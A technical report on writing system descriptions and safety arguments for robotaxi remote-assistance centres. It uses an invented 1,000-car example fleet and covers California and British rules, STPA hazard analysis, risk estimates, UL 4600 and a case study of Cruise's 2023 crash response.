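The entries below fill in the template for the invented fleet of 1,000 cars. The waiting times come from the staffing formula, and the other details are made up to show how precise an entry should be.

### Purpose, functions and authority

| Item | Entry for the example fleet |
|---|---|
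| Purpose and limits | The centre supports up to 1,000 driverless taxis in one city, from 5 am to 1 am, on roads with limits of up to 35 mph. Staff do not watch the road for hazards. |
| Functions | Assistants answer cars' questions and propose paths. Passenger agents talk to riders. Dispatchers assign trips and mark areas to avoid. The incident desk speaks to the police and sends crews. The ADS performs the dynamic driving task during all of this work. Nobody drives remotely. If a car cannot continue, a crew member drives it away. |

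The assessor needs the largest fleet size because the figures for staff and waiting times hold only up to that size. The sentence about hazards is needed because readers tend to assume that staff with screens are watching the road. The assessor can also compare that sentence with the safety case. If an argument there relies on staff noticing a cyclist, one of the two documents is wrong.

The functions show what the staff do, and the entry on authority shows how far they may go. Here a vague entry stands beside an adequate one:

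| Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Remote assistants guide vehicles through complex situations and can intervene if necessary. | Assistants may answer a car's questions, choose between lanes that it offers and propose a path of up to 50 metres. The ADS refuses any path that its sensors show to be blocked. Two assistants must agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Any assistant can order a stop in the car's current path, but only on the instruction of an emergency official or the shift lead. The ADS does the braking, and the car then stays put until the shift lead releases it. Nobody in the centre can steer a car, make it accelerate or raise its speed limit. |

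The vague entry fits both Aurora, which rules out remote driving, and Tesla, which allows it. "Intervene" could mean anything from sending a suggestion to driving the car remotely. Engineers can easily make the mistake of listing functions without limits, because they are used to describing what a system can do. The adequate entry lists things that an assessor can test at a workstation. For example, the assessor can propose a blocked path and see whether the car refuses it, or have a single assistant try to direct a car past a school bus.

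### Triggers, staff and the link

| Item | Entry for the example fleet |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A car requests help if it has stood still for ten seconds without finding a way forward, if it cannot interpret a signal or a person directing traffic, or after any contact with a person or object. On an ordinary day the average wait is 1.4 seconds, and 5% of requests wait longer than ten seconds. If every car sends a request within the same five minutes, the last waits 37 minutes. |
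| Staffing rule | Software gives each request to a free assistant with the right certificate. The number on duty is the smallest that keeps the share of requests waiting over ten seconds to 6% or less. For 1,000 cars it is 12. For each absent assistant, the shift lead withdraws 100 cars. If fewer than nine are present, the shift lead recalculates. Assistants take a foundation course and a test for each type of question, and repeat the tests every six months. |

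The triggers determine how much work reaches the centre. If engineers cut the ten-second threshold to five, the number of requests may rise sharply, making the staffing figures out of date. An assessor can compare the triggers with the operational design domain. If the area has a level crossing and no trigger covers it, either the ADS handles crossings alone or someone forgot to include a trigger.

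The response times include the 37-minute wait because the 1.4-second average hides it.

California requires the process for setting staff numbers rather than one fixed figure. This is sensible because the assessor can check a rule, and it still applies when somebody is ill and a stated figure of 12 assistants is no longer true. With 11 assistants and 1,000 cars, 12% of requests would wait longer than ten seconds, twice the permitted share. Withdrawing 100 cars would reduce this to between 5% and 6%, which is within the limit.

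The regulations require the company to explain how the data that assistants see help them understand the scene, so a list of cameras is not enough. The simplest way to explain this is to list the views needed to answer each type of question. For a possible school bus, the example fleet's entry could list the live front camera, the previous 20 seconds of video and an enlarged image in which a stop arm is visible from 40 metres away. The assessor can then check at a workstation whether the arm is visible.

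Companies are more used to reporting latency, but often not in a form that an assessor can use:

| Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Assistants see the road in near real time, with an average latency of 200 milliseconds. | From the camera lens to the assistant's screen, the delay averaged 0.22 seconds over the past three months. From the assistant's keyboard to the car's computer it averaged 0.08 seconds. The maximum from lens to screen is one second, because the workstation then hides the picture and treats the link as lost. The maximum from keyboard to car is half a second, after which the car rejects the answer. Testers added delays up to these limits to 400 staged requests, and an annex lists the wrong answers at each delay. |

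Companies often give an average without a maximum. Of the seven that answered Senator Markey, only May Mobility gave both in the published figures. The companies may have told the department more in any permit applications.

A maximum delay is hard to state because a delay can grow until the link fails. The adequate entry therefore treats the maximum as a design decision, setting the delay at which the system stops using the picture or the answer. This is more useful than the longest delay recorded so far, because a longer one could occur next month.

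### When nobody answers

The fallback item covers what the car and the centre do when help does not come.

| Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|
| If remote assistance is unavailable, the vehicle achieves a minimal risk condition. | **Unanswered request:** after 20 seconds the car looks again for its own way forward. After 60 seconds it drives to the nearest stopping place it can reach without help. If it can reach none, it stays where it is with its hazard lights on, and its request moves to the front of the queue. After three minutes the incident desk sends a crew. **Surge:** once 50 requests are waiting, the shift lead stops new trips, and crews go only to cars that block a junction or an emergency route. **Lost link:** the car drives itself to the nearest stopping place. The incident desk sends a crew after five minutes without contact. |

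The vague entry may be accurate. By one account, the cars that stopped all over Wuhan in March had followed a "minimal risk strategy". But the centre's work begins when a car stops, and the entry omits where the car stops, how long it stays there and who fetches it.

A system description can easily omit requests that the centre leaves unanswered, because neither list names them. California requires the description to explain what happens when a link is lost or degraded and after a minimal risk condition, and the British guidance mentions "fallback protocols". A description that dealt only with lost links could satisfy both lists without covering a backlog of requests like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

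Precise entries also make mistakes easier to find. Without its surge rule, the adequate entry would require the incident desk to send a crew to every car that had waited three minutes. If all 1,000 cars sent a request within five minutes, more than 900 would wait that long, and no operator has 900 crews. Nobody could have found this problem in the vague entry because it contains no numbers.

### Sites, partners and changes

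| Item | Entry for the example fleet |
|---|---|
| Sites | Two sites in different cities, with six assistants on duty at each and separate power supplies, networks and login servers. Electronic locks record who enters. Nobody works from home. If one site fails, the operator withdraws 500 cars within 20 minutes. Of the remaining requests, 18% then wait over ten seconds. |
| Interfaces | A contractor employs the staff at the second site. The operator's head of remote operations is responsible for training, certificates and error rates at both, receives the contractor's error records every day and can withdraw any certificate at once. The ADS manufacturer receives a report of every wrong answer. The centre also has named contacts at two mobile networks, the police, the fire service and the towing company. |
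| Change history | Version 4, 1 October 2026. Largest fleet raised from 800 cars to 1,000, and assistants on duty from 10 to 12. Approved by the head of safety. Regulator informed on 14 September. |

The description lists the sites mainly so that the assessor can work out what can fail at the same time. It includes the figure of 18% because a smaller team keeps more cars waiting, even with half the fleet withdrawn. To stay near the usual limit of 6%, the operator would have to withdraw about 600 cars. The 20 minutes also matter because the queue grows by nearly five requests a minute until cars start to leave. The entry on access and home working covers the British questions about physical security and insider risk, and a full application would attach the risk assessment for each role.

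The most common fault in describing contracted staff is that nobody is named as responsible for them. An assessor who reads "A specialist partner provides trained assistants" has to guess who checks the training. California allows assistants to be contractors, but the manufacturer must immediately remove any who no longer meet the requirements. It can do so only if it finds out, and a named person, a daily record and a right to withdraw certificates make this possible.

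The remaining interfaces matter because incidents often go wrong between organisations, when each assumes that the other has acted, for example by calling a tow truck. Some of these arrangements also appear in the plan that a Californian manufacturer publishes for the emergency services, which has to include the remote staff's roles, services and hours. If the plan lists a service as available until midnight but the cars run until 1 am, the police can see the mismatch.

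The change history helps an assessor check whether the evidence still applies to the current centre. If the operator tested its response times with 800 cars and ten assistants, the assessor should ask what it has tested since version 4. For a British pilot, the authorities decide case by case which changes a company must report in advance, but the guidance refers to vehicle hardware and software, which does not obviously include a new shift pattern. The company therefore needs its own rule, and a simple one is to issue a new version whenever any number, name or place in the ten entries changes.

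### A description or all the evidence

California's draft of April 2025 called for a completed safety case "accompanied" by its evidence. After 80 written comments and a public hearing, the department revised the text twice and reduced the requirement to a "comprehensive description" that explains how the evidence supports the case.

One reason California DMV gives is that the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also says the word "completed" was wrong, because a manufacturer has to keep refining its safety case throughout the life of the ADS. There is no single overarching standard for such systems, so the DMV wants companies to state which standards and methods they used instead of claiming compliance with one. The department also dropped a requirement to submit a revised case within ten business days of any material change, after commenters objected that it was unclear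 what counted as material and that each revision would require more technical evidence.

The argument about volume is a good one for a remote centre, because the example fleet sends 7.3 million requests a year and no regulator is going to read the logs. But the applicant writes the description, and so decides what the regulator can notice. "Every assistant passes a test on school buses before answering questions about them" could be true of a centre that gets one such question in fifty wrong, and only the records would show the errors.

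To guard against this, the department can request more information and consult outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. If a company misrepresents safety information, the department can suspend its deployment permit immediately. But an official has to suspect a gap before asking about it, and a description can be incomplete without containing a false statement. Once the permit is in force, the department relies heavily on a "request for information", which by definition concerns an incident that has already happened. The draft deployment rules gave companies ten days to reply, but the final rules require a good-faith effort to reply within a reasonable time.

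I find the department's reasoning weakest on stranded vehicles. It proposed that companies state the response times, locations and number of the people who retrieve them, then withdrew the proposal because these figures vary with operational needs. The number of assistants on duty also varies, and the department dealt with this well by requiring companies to state how they set the number. It could have done the same for retrieval crews. The state's new law on remote staffing has since covered part of this gap, with a duty to send technicians and guidelines for their arrival times.

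A description can omit the full evidence if it includes an index to it. For each factual statement, the company would list the test or record supporting it, the date, the sample size, the result and where the assessor can find the original. This would add only a few pages, and the department would know what to request.

The department could also choose its own random sample of requests and have an expert check the answers. If 300 answers contained no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would be free of mistakes only about one time in twenty. For the example fleet, 1% would still be 200 wrong answers a day. Most would concern something harmless, such as whether a car is clean, so the expert should draw a separate sample from the questions where a wrong answer could send a car past a school bus or through a red light.

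## Building the safety argument for the centre

After writing the system description, the company starts the safety argument by deciding whether the fleet's safety relies on the centre at all, because this determines what it has to prove.

### Safe without an answer, or because of one

A company can make a stand-alone argument, that its vehicles are safe even if nobody at the centre answers. The lorry developer Waabi starts from this position in its safety self-assessment, which defines a highly autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without any remote autonomy connection".

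The alternative is a reliance argument, in which the operator argues that the risk is acceptable because staff answer correctly and in time. Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) assume something close to this for a model fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*. They treat remote supervisors, who cannot steer but monitor the vehicles and intervene in emergencies, as an extra layer of safety.

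| | Stand-alone argument | Reliance argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle is safe if nobody answers | Risk is acceptable because staff answer correctly and in time |
| Vehicle | Recognises what it cannot handle, and can wait safely for as long as necessary | Requests help early enough for an answer to be useful |
| Staff | May be slow or absent | Are accurate and fast on each type of question, including late in a shift |
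| Link | May fail without creating danger | Works wherever the vehicles go |
| Whole fleet | Every car can stop at once without creating a new hazard | Staff can cope when every car asks at once |

The stand-alone argument is better for anything urgent. In the example fleet's surge, the last car waits 37 minutes for a reply, so handling a hazard that develops within seconds cannot depend on one. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA for the British Department for Transport, recommends that a vehicle using wireless data should stay safe if the signals are lost or corrupted. A wrong answer is arguably a corrupted signal too, although it is correctly formatted and the car has no technical reason to distrust it.

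A company that relies on its staff can at least restrict the fleet to places where they can help. Ma and colleagues suggest a "Fleet Operational Design Domain", narrower than the domain the developer sets, that would exclude, for example, streets with unreliable mobile coverage.

### Claiming one and depending on the other

A company can argue in good faith that its vehicles are safe without remote help and still depend on its staff. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a vehicle fails to request help when it should, cannot stay safe while it waits, or receives bad advice. Tests in which nobody answers the vehicle's request cover only whether it stays safe while it waits.

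A car that can stop safely without the centre often still depends on it to restart safely. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on leaving the minimal risk condition, reports that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation. The European rules accept either human interaction or the ADS's own checks that the cause of the stop has gone. If the person confirming the restart overlooks a damaged wheel, the car returns to traffic in a dangerous state.

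Definitions of remote assistance can also hide a fleet's dependence on it for safety. In SAE's definition, remote assistance helps a vehicle continue its trip when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that such a situation could lead to unreasonable risk, so assistance can matter for safety. BSI excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, but a note to its definition says that remote assistance supports safety. Neither definition is evidence of what a particular centre does.

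A practical way to test a safety case is to read it twice, first assuming that every answer from the centre is missing, then assuming that every answer is the opposite of the right one. Most robotaxi cases would probably hold up better on the first reading. A company with such a case needs a stand-alone argument for missing answers and a reliance argument for wrong ones, and it should state openly that it needs both.

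The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM) takes a similar view in *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding method paper. The paper states that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, that intervention belongs in the safety demonstration.

### One question at a red light

To find out how an answer could cause harm, the company needs a hazard analysis of the loop between car and assistant. A common method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems with a lot of software. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains the procedure. The analyst draws a controller, the actions it can take, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The analyst then checks whether each action could cause harm if the controller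 takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause each harmful case and writes requirements to prevent it.

Suppose one of the example fleet's cars reaches a temporary traffic light at roadworks, where both directions share a single lane. Low sun shines into its camera, so it asks the centre whether the light is green. The assistant is the controller, the answer is the action, the car is the controlled process and the video is the feedback. The hazard is that the car enters the lane while traffic is coming the other way. The numbers in the requirements are invented.

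| Unsafe action | How it could cause harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer missing | Drivers behind the car lose patience and overtake it into the single lane | After 60 seconds the car leaves for a stopping place it can reach unaided; if there is none, its request goes to the front of the queue |
| Answer wrong | The assistant answers "green" when the light is red | Two assistants must agree on "green", and "cannot tell" counts as red |
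| Answer too early | The assistant answers from rewound video before checking the live picture | The workstation accepts no answer until the live picture has been on screen for two seconds |
| Answer too late | "Green" arrives after the light has turned red | Each answer carries the time of the picture on screen when the assistant gave it, and the car rejects it if that picture is over 1.5 seconds old |
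| Answer sent to the wrong vehicle | Two of the fleet's cars face each other across the roadworks, and one receives the other's "green" | Each answer carries the numbers of the car and the request, and the car rejects any mismatch |
| Answer applied after the scene changed | The car waits for a cyclist before setting off, and meanwhile the light turns red | "Green" expires if the car has not moved within two seconds, and the car must ask again |

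In the last row, the camera, the link, the assistant and the ADS all behave as designed, and the car still drives into oncoming traffic. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, identifies the ability to find such hazards as STPA's main advantage over older methods that look for broken components.

The analysis also shows that two requirements conflict, because two assistants are unlikely to answer at the same moment and the first "green" may expire before the second arrives. The company could show both assistants the same live picture and count only answers that arrive close together. It might be better to let the car move a metre or two, if that is safe, so that its own camera can read the light.

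The wording of the question matters too. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls for guidance that a vehicle can interpret safely and unambiguously. For example, if the roadworks have two lights, "green" is ambiguous unless the car and the assistant both link it to the same light.

Published analyses cover human errors unevenly. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German application of STPA to a driverless vehicle, calls remote operation an important source of unsafe control actions. It then sets human errors aside and concentrates on conditions around the vehicle, such as the weather. A safety case for the centre must address human errors.

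Ma and colleagues included human errors in their hazard analysis. They combined STPA with three other methods, including fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. They found 20 hazard scenarios and derived more than 60 precautions, which they ranked by effect on safety and by the resources needed. Training remote supervisors and managing organisational change were among the top priorities. The study is qualitative, so a company can use it to check its list of hazards for gaps but not to estimate how often each hazard will occur.

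### The claims and their evidence

The requirements now become claims in the safety case. Many companies draw these as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with the overall goal at the top, smaller goals below it and pieces of evidence at the bottom. HORIBA MIRA would not make the format compulsory, because ordinary text can present the same argument. For the example fleet the tree might read:

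- **Top claim:** with up to 1,000 cars on the roads in the system description, remote assistance exposes nobody to unreasonable risk.
  - **Cars stay safe without an answer.**
    - A car requests help or stops whenever it cannot continue safely by itself. *Evidence:* simulator trials with ambiguous scenes, and logs of drives in which the car carried on but reviewers think it should have asked.
    - A car can wait where it stops for as long as the longest queue lasts. *Evidence:* road tests on every route, and a simulated failure drill in which no car receives an answer.
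  - **Wrong answers rarely endanger anyone.**
    - Assistants seldom answer safety-relevant questions wrongly. *Evidence:* staff tests at the start and end of shifts, and expert review of a random sample of logs.
    - Cars reject dangerous answers. *Evidence:* simulator trials with deliberately wrong answers, including misread signals.
  - **Each answer reaches the right car while it is still true.** *Evidence:* failure drills in which testers delay, swap and repeat messages, and logs of every answer that a car rejected as late or mismatched.
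  - **The centre remains as good as it was when the company tested it.** *Evidence:* audits of training records, certificates and changes, and monthly error rates.

The company also has to explain why these claims are enough to support the top one. The reason comes from the hazard analysis, which shows that an answer can be missing, wrong, badly timed or misdirected. The tree has a claim for each of these failures. It also has a claim that the centre remains as good as it was, because all the other evidence describes the past.

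The claims at the bottom of the safety argument need the most precise wording. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) describes new guidance from the AVSC, which also issued the disputed document on remote assistance. The new guidance concentrates on the "lowest-level claims", which must be detailed enough to test. A claim such as "Assistants seldom answer wrongly" could not be tested until the company replaced "seldom" with a number.

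The safety case should also record the reasons to doubt each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call these defeaters in their Assurance 2.0 method, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to self-driving vehicles. One defeater for the staff tests is that assistants look more carefully than usual because they know they are being tested. The company could answer it by adding unannounced staged requests to ordinary shifts. If the company has no answer, the doubt should stay in the case where the assessor can see it.

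### How often a wrong answer might matter

A rough calculation can show which of these claims most needs better evidence. The example fleet sends 20,000 requests a day. All the rates and ranges below are invented. The last column shows how the yearly total changes when each rate moves across its range while the others stay fixed.

| Step | Rate | Left per day | Possible range | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
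| The request is safety-relevant | 1% | 200 | 0.5–2% | 0.4–1.5 |
| The assistant answers it wrongly | 1% | 2 | 0.5–2% | 0.4–1.5 |
| The car fails to reject the answer | 10% | 0.2 | 1–50% | 0.07–3.7 |
| The car meets a real conflict | 1% | 0.002 | 0.3–3% | 0.2–2.2 |

A real conflict means somebody is in the car's way when it follows the wrong answer. A rate of 0.002 a day comes to about 0.7 events a year, or one every 16 months. Not all of these would be collisions, because the car or the other person might still brake in time.

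The most uncertain figure is how often the car rejects a wrong answer. The company can measure its staff's error rate fairly quickly. The fleet sends about 6,000 safety-relevant requests a month, and if experts reviewed them all they would find about 60 wrong answers, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25% either way. The rejection rate is harder to measure because it depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that nine out of ten wrong answers in the simulator are paths blocked by something solid, which the car always rejects, and the tenth is a misread signal, which it accepts. The measured rejection rate is then 90%. If half of the wrong answers on real roads concern signals, the car rejects only 50% of all wrong answers and the total rises to 3.7 events a year.

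The multiplication also assumes that the car is equally likely to reject a wrong answer whatever caused it. But the assistant and the ADS rely on the same cameras. If low sun makes a red light look green, it may mislead the assistant and leave the ADS with no evidence against the answer. Suppose that one wrong answer in five comes from a misleading picture, and that the car never rejects those. Of two wrong answers a day, the car accepts all of the 0.4 that come from misleading pictures and 10% of the other 1.6, for a total of 0.56 instead of 0.2. That is about two events a year, nearly three times the first estimate, although each staff member's error rate is unchanged.

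Having a second assistant check 200 requests a day would add only 1% to the centre's work. If the two assistants made mistakes independently, both would be wrong about one time in 10,000. But if a fifth of mistakes come from a picture that misleads them both, they will both be wrong at least one time in 500. Giving the second assistant different information would help more than showing them the same picture. This could be another camera's view or video from a different car at the same junction.

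A clean record is weak evidence of safety because it can easily be due to luck. At 0.7 events a year, the fleet has about an even chance of having none in its first year, and even at two events a year the chance is about one in eight. HORIBA MIRA recommends counting failures that happened to do no harm, such as a vehicle failing to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement. For the centre, that means counting every wrong answer that a car followed. Under the first estimate, there would be about 73 a year, which is enough to reveal a trend.

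### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover

Two documents provide a framework for the centre's safety argument, but neither specifies how good the centre must be. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the American standard usually known as UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate safety cases for autonomous vehicles. It uses "item" for whatever the safety case covers, because services and support processes outside the vehicle may also affect safety. Remote assistance appears to be one such service, since an assistant's answer can send a car through a red light.

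However, the standard assumes that nobody supervises the driving in normal operation. It does not cover the risk people add or remove when they drive or take responsibility for monitoring the system, so a remote supervisor's vigilance and a remote driver's skill are outside its scope. A company that uses remote supervisors or remote drivers needs additional evidence, even if its safety case fully conforms to UL 4600.

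A finding of conformity also has limits. According to UL, the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so an assessor could not use it to decide whether 0.7 events a year is too many. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report states how far the case meets the standard's requirements but does not reveal the case's contents.

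The international specification ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of an ADS. It has a clause on prerequisites and assumptions outside the ADS and another on verifying them, and its examples include the organisation of a robotaxi service (ISO, 2025). Claims about the centre can usefully be treated as assumptions of this kind. If the manufacturer's calculation uses a staff error rate of 1%, for example, somebody has to check that figure.

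The specification, published in April 2025, exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before then. That must include many of the robotaxis now on the road. ISO has listed the specification for revision since December 2025, so a company that cites it should state the edition.

### Who owns the argument

If the manufacturer and the operator are separate companies, neither has all the evidence. HORIBA MIRA proposes two connected safety cases. The manufacturer would submit a report on its system safety case, which covers the vehicle, and the operator would submit one on its deployment safety case, which covers the service on particular roads. If one company does both jobs, it can submit both reports. The regulator would receive summaries and could demand the full cases.

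For the example fleet, the manufacturer would have to show that the car rejects late, mismatched and dangerous answers. The operator would be responsible for claims about staff accuracy, waiting times and training. The claim that wrong answers rarely endanger anyone needs evidence from both companies, so it is the one each is most likely to leave to the other. One of them should therefore be responsible for the whole estimate of this risk, including the parts that use the other's figures.

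The operator's safety case needs to cover specific places. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the operational design domain from a "target operating domain", which names the actual routes. With low sun, for example, the manufacturer can test its cameras against glare in general, while the operator can find out that one set of traffic lights on the evening route to the station faces due west.

Changes need as much coordination as the original safety cases did. Under the proposal, the company planning a change would record it in a change proposal, and both companies would assess its effects. HORIBA MIRA warns that a change in operations may contradict an assumption that the manufacturer never wrote down. For example, the operator might stop showing assistants the previous 20 seconds of video to save time. The car's software would not change, but the manufacturer's tests may have depended on answers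 from people who had seen that video.

The 2022 proposal concerned low-speed vehicles and drew on guidance for trials and railways because there were no large commercial fleets to study. Its division of the work still seems sound, but it depends on the companies sharing what they know. Ma and colleagues were unsure whether fleet operators know enough about the ADS to keep it safe. Australia's National Transport Commission has considered placing the duty for safe remote operation on either the company responsible for the ADS or a separate party (NTC). If it chooses a separate party, how the two companies share information becomes part of the safety case.

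### What companies have published

Full safety cases are confidential, so outsiders have to judge from frameworks and audits. Aurora has published the top four levels of claims in its framework. The overall claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is safe in normal operation; it is safe when faults occur; it is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events; the company corrects the safety problems it finds; and the enterprise is trustworthy.

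None of the five claims mentions remote staff, although Aurora says the framework covers the whole enterprise as well as the vehicle. Interiano's claim that a lorry stays safe if nobody answers would fit under the claim about faults. A wrong answer from remote staff is harder to place, because no equipment has failed and nobody has misused anything. Beuse reports that Aurora has completed safety cases for several driverless releases, but the published framework gives the claims without the evidence for them.

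Waymo chose independent audits. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance was one of two, and that the other covered its safety case programme:

| | Remote assistance programme | Safety case programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Training and working practices, with a site visit of several days | Policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, with staff interviews |
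| What they compared it with | AVSC guidance on remote assistance | AVSC guidance on assessing safety cases, and the standard ISO 15026-2 |
| Result | Policies and practices follow the guidance | The programme follows the guidance and satisfies the standard |

These audits are better evidence than a company's own statements, because the auditors watched people at work and checked that staff applied the written policies. The audits support the claim that the centre remains well run. However, the published results include no error rate for the assistants and no rejection rate for the cars, the figures that matter most in the estimate. An assessor would have to obtain both from Waymo.

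The audit's choice of benchmark is also open to criticism. Koopman thinks the AVSC document on remote assistance needs a lot of work before it deals with practical safety concerns. AVSC published further guidance on training and human factors in August 2026, after the audit, so a new audit could test more than the first.

Waymo also says in the announcement that its cars do not "rely solely" on what agents tell them. This is probably true, but the cars may still rely partly on agents' answers. By that description, Waymo needs a reliance argument for at least some types of question.

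### Critics and their replies

Koopman makes the critics' case with a thought experiment. A shuttle follows a line on the road, so the only decisions are when to stop and when to go at traffic lights. At first a driver on board works the pedals. The driver then moves to a remote centre and presses "stop" and "go" buttons, and later presses them only when the computer's reading of a light's colour is uncertain. Finally, the company changes the driver's title to assistant but leaves the technology unchanged. Koopman sees no obvious point at which this person stopped being responsible for a wrong "go".

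The companies' defenders reply that the vehicle can still reject an instruction. A reader of one of Koopman's earlier articles suggests that an assistant might relax a vehicle's ordinary driving rules while leaving its basic collision avoidance on. But in the example of the red light in low sun, the car may have nothing to avoid until it is already in the lane.

Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who do not fly the aircraft. The comparison is fair, but it supports the critics more than the companies. A controller's mistakes can cause harm even though the pilot has the controls, and the aviation industry puts great effort into preventing those mistakes.

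The disagreement is partly about how many wrong answers the vehicles reject, which the companies could measure for each type of question. If the vehicles reject nearly all of them, the stand-alone argument is much stronger than Koopman allows. If the vehicles follow most wrong answers about traffic lights, a company has to show that its staff almost never give wrong answers to those questions.

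## Handling emergencies, police contact and stranded vehicles

In an emergency, the centre has to respond to people as well as vehicles. A firefighter standing next to a robotaxi does not know whom to ask for and cannot wait in a queue behind routine vehicle requests for help, such as with traffic cones.

### California's duties since July 2026

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what the manufacturer of a deployed fleet must certify from 1 July 2026. It applies to driverless vehicles with a maximum loaded weight below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), and requires:

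- a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, open whenever a vehicle is on a public road, which staff who know the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds
- a two-way voice device that lets an official near the vehicle reach such staff, also within 30 seconds
- remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- an instruction to the fleet to leave or avoid an area, within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message

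An official uses an emergency geofencing message to instruct driverless vehicles to leave or avoid a place because of an emergency. The official can send it by any common means and identify the place by address, junction or coordinates.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets nearly the same rules for test fleets, but adds that public agencies must be able to use the telephone line free of charge. This list does not cover heavy lorries, but their manufacturers still need a line that staff answer within 30 seconds, because the plan they publish for the emergency services must include one.

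The third duty joins the three powers with "or", so a company might argue that the power to immobilise a car is enough. That power would not help if the car had already stopped in front of a fire station and needed to be moved.

Answering within 30 seconds is also harder to guarantee than it looks. Suppose the example fleet's incident desk receives 30 six-minute calls in a bad hour. By the queueing formula used for assistants, 47% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds with four people at the desk, 8% with six and just under 1% with eight. The person who answers must also know the car's situation. An officer may report only that a white car is blocking Mill Street, so the desk needs to be able to search by street as well as by number plate.

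### A crash with a person hurt

Suppose one of the example fleet's cars hits a cyclist. The times for the centre's own steps are invented.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, stay put, switch on the hazard lights and alert the centre | ADS | At once |
| Find the cyclist on camera; if nobody can see them, assume they are under the car | Incident desk | 15 seconds |
| Immobilise the car | Incident desk | 20 seconds |
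| Call an ambulance and the police, and talk to people at the scene through the car | Two people at the incident desk | 1 minute |
| Send a crew and save the car's recordings | Incident desk | 5 minutes |
| Release the car | Incident desk, when the official in charge agrees | No limit |
| Inform the authorities | Head of safety | Britain: first report within 24 hours, another within 30 days. California: a copy of the federal crash report, by the federal deadline |

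After a driverless car hits a person, the first step is to keep it still, because moving even a few metres can be much more dangerous than staying. This differs from the usual response to stopping in a traffic lane, which is to move out of the lane because somebody may drive into the car.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise moved after hitting a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. It gives this order of events:

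| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | A Nissan with a human driver hits a pedestrian and throws her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hits her. It then drags her about 20 feet. |
| Seconds later | The car produces a short recording for the remote assistance team in Arizona. |
| By about 9:45 pm | Support staff reach the scene. A contractor there sees blood two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. |
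| 2:14 am | The car's full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives a notification. |
| 3:45 am | An engineer works out from the Arizona data that the car moved with the woman underneath, and tells colleagues. |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive a link to the full video. |

According to notes from Cruise's review, one remote assistant saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise had made mass redundancies. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening.

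It is also unclear whether the car or the remote assistance team misjudged the crash. In Cruise's public account, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled forward. But notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning attribute the label "minor collision" to the remote assistance team. The car's error seems the more likely cause of the dragging, since a remote assistant found the car already pulling over. Its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a whole block while looking for a place to stop. It reportedly stopped after 20 feet because it detected interference with a tyre.

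Cruise began briefing officials on 3 October. Before meeting Cruise, NHTSA asked whether the ADS or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. In preparatory notes, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Yet in that meeting and those with the mayor's office and California's DMV, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. In all three, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw it without trouble and, according to Cruise employees, discussed the dragging in full.

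NHTSA received the video file within hours, and Stanford CIS notes that Cruise's 30-day report to the agency mentioned the dragging. But documents seen by Bloomberg News show that early messages to some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman (Fortune, 2024). The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

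Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that Cruise set out to mislead them. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed none of the regulators, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. Its timeline is more reliable because much of it comes from messages written that night.

Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents. At least one employee said that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive", and Quinn Emanuel found other signs of this.

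### What the present rules would have changed

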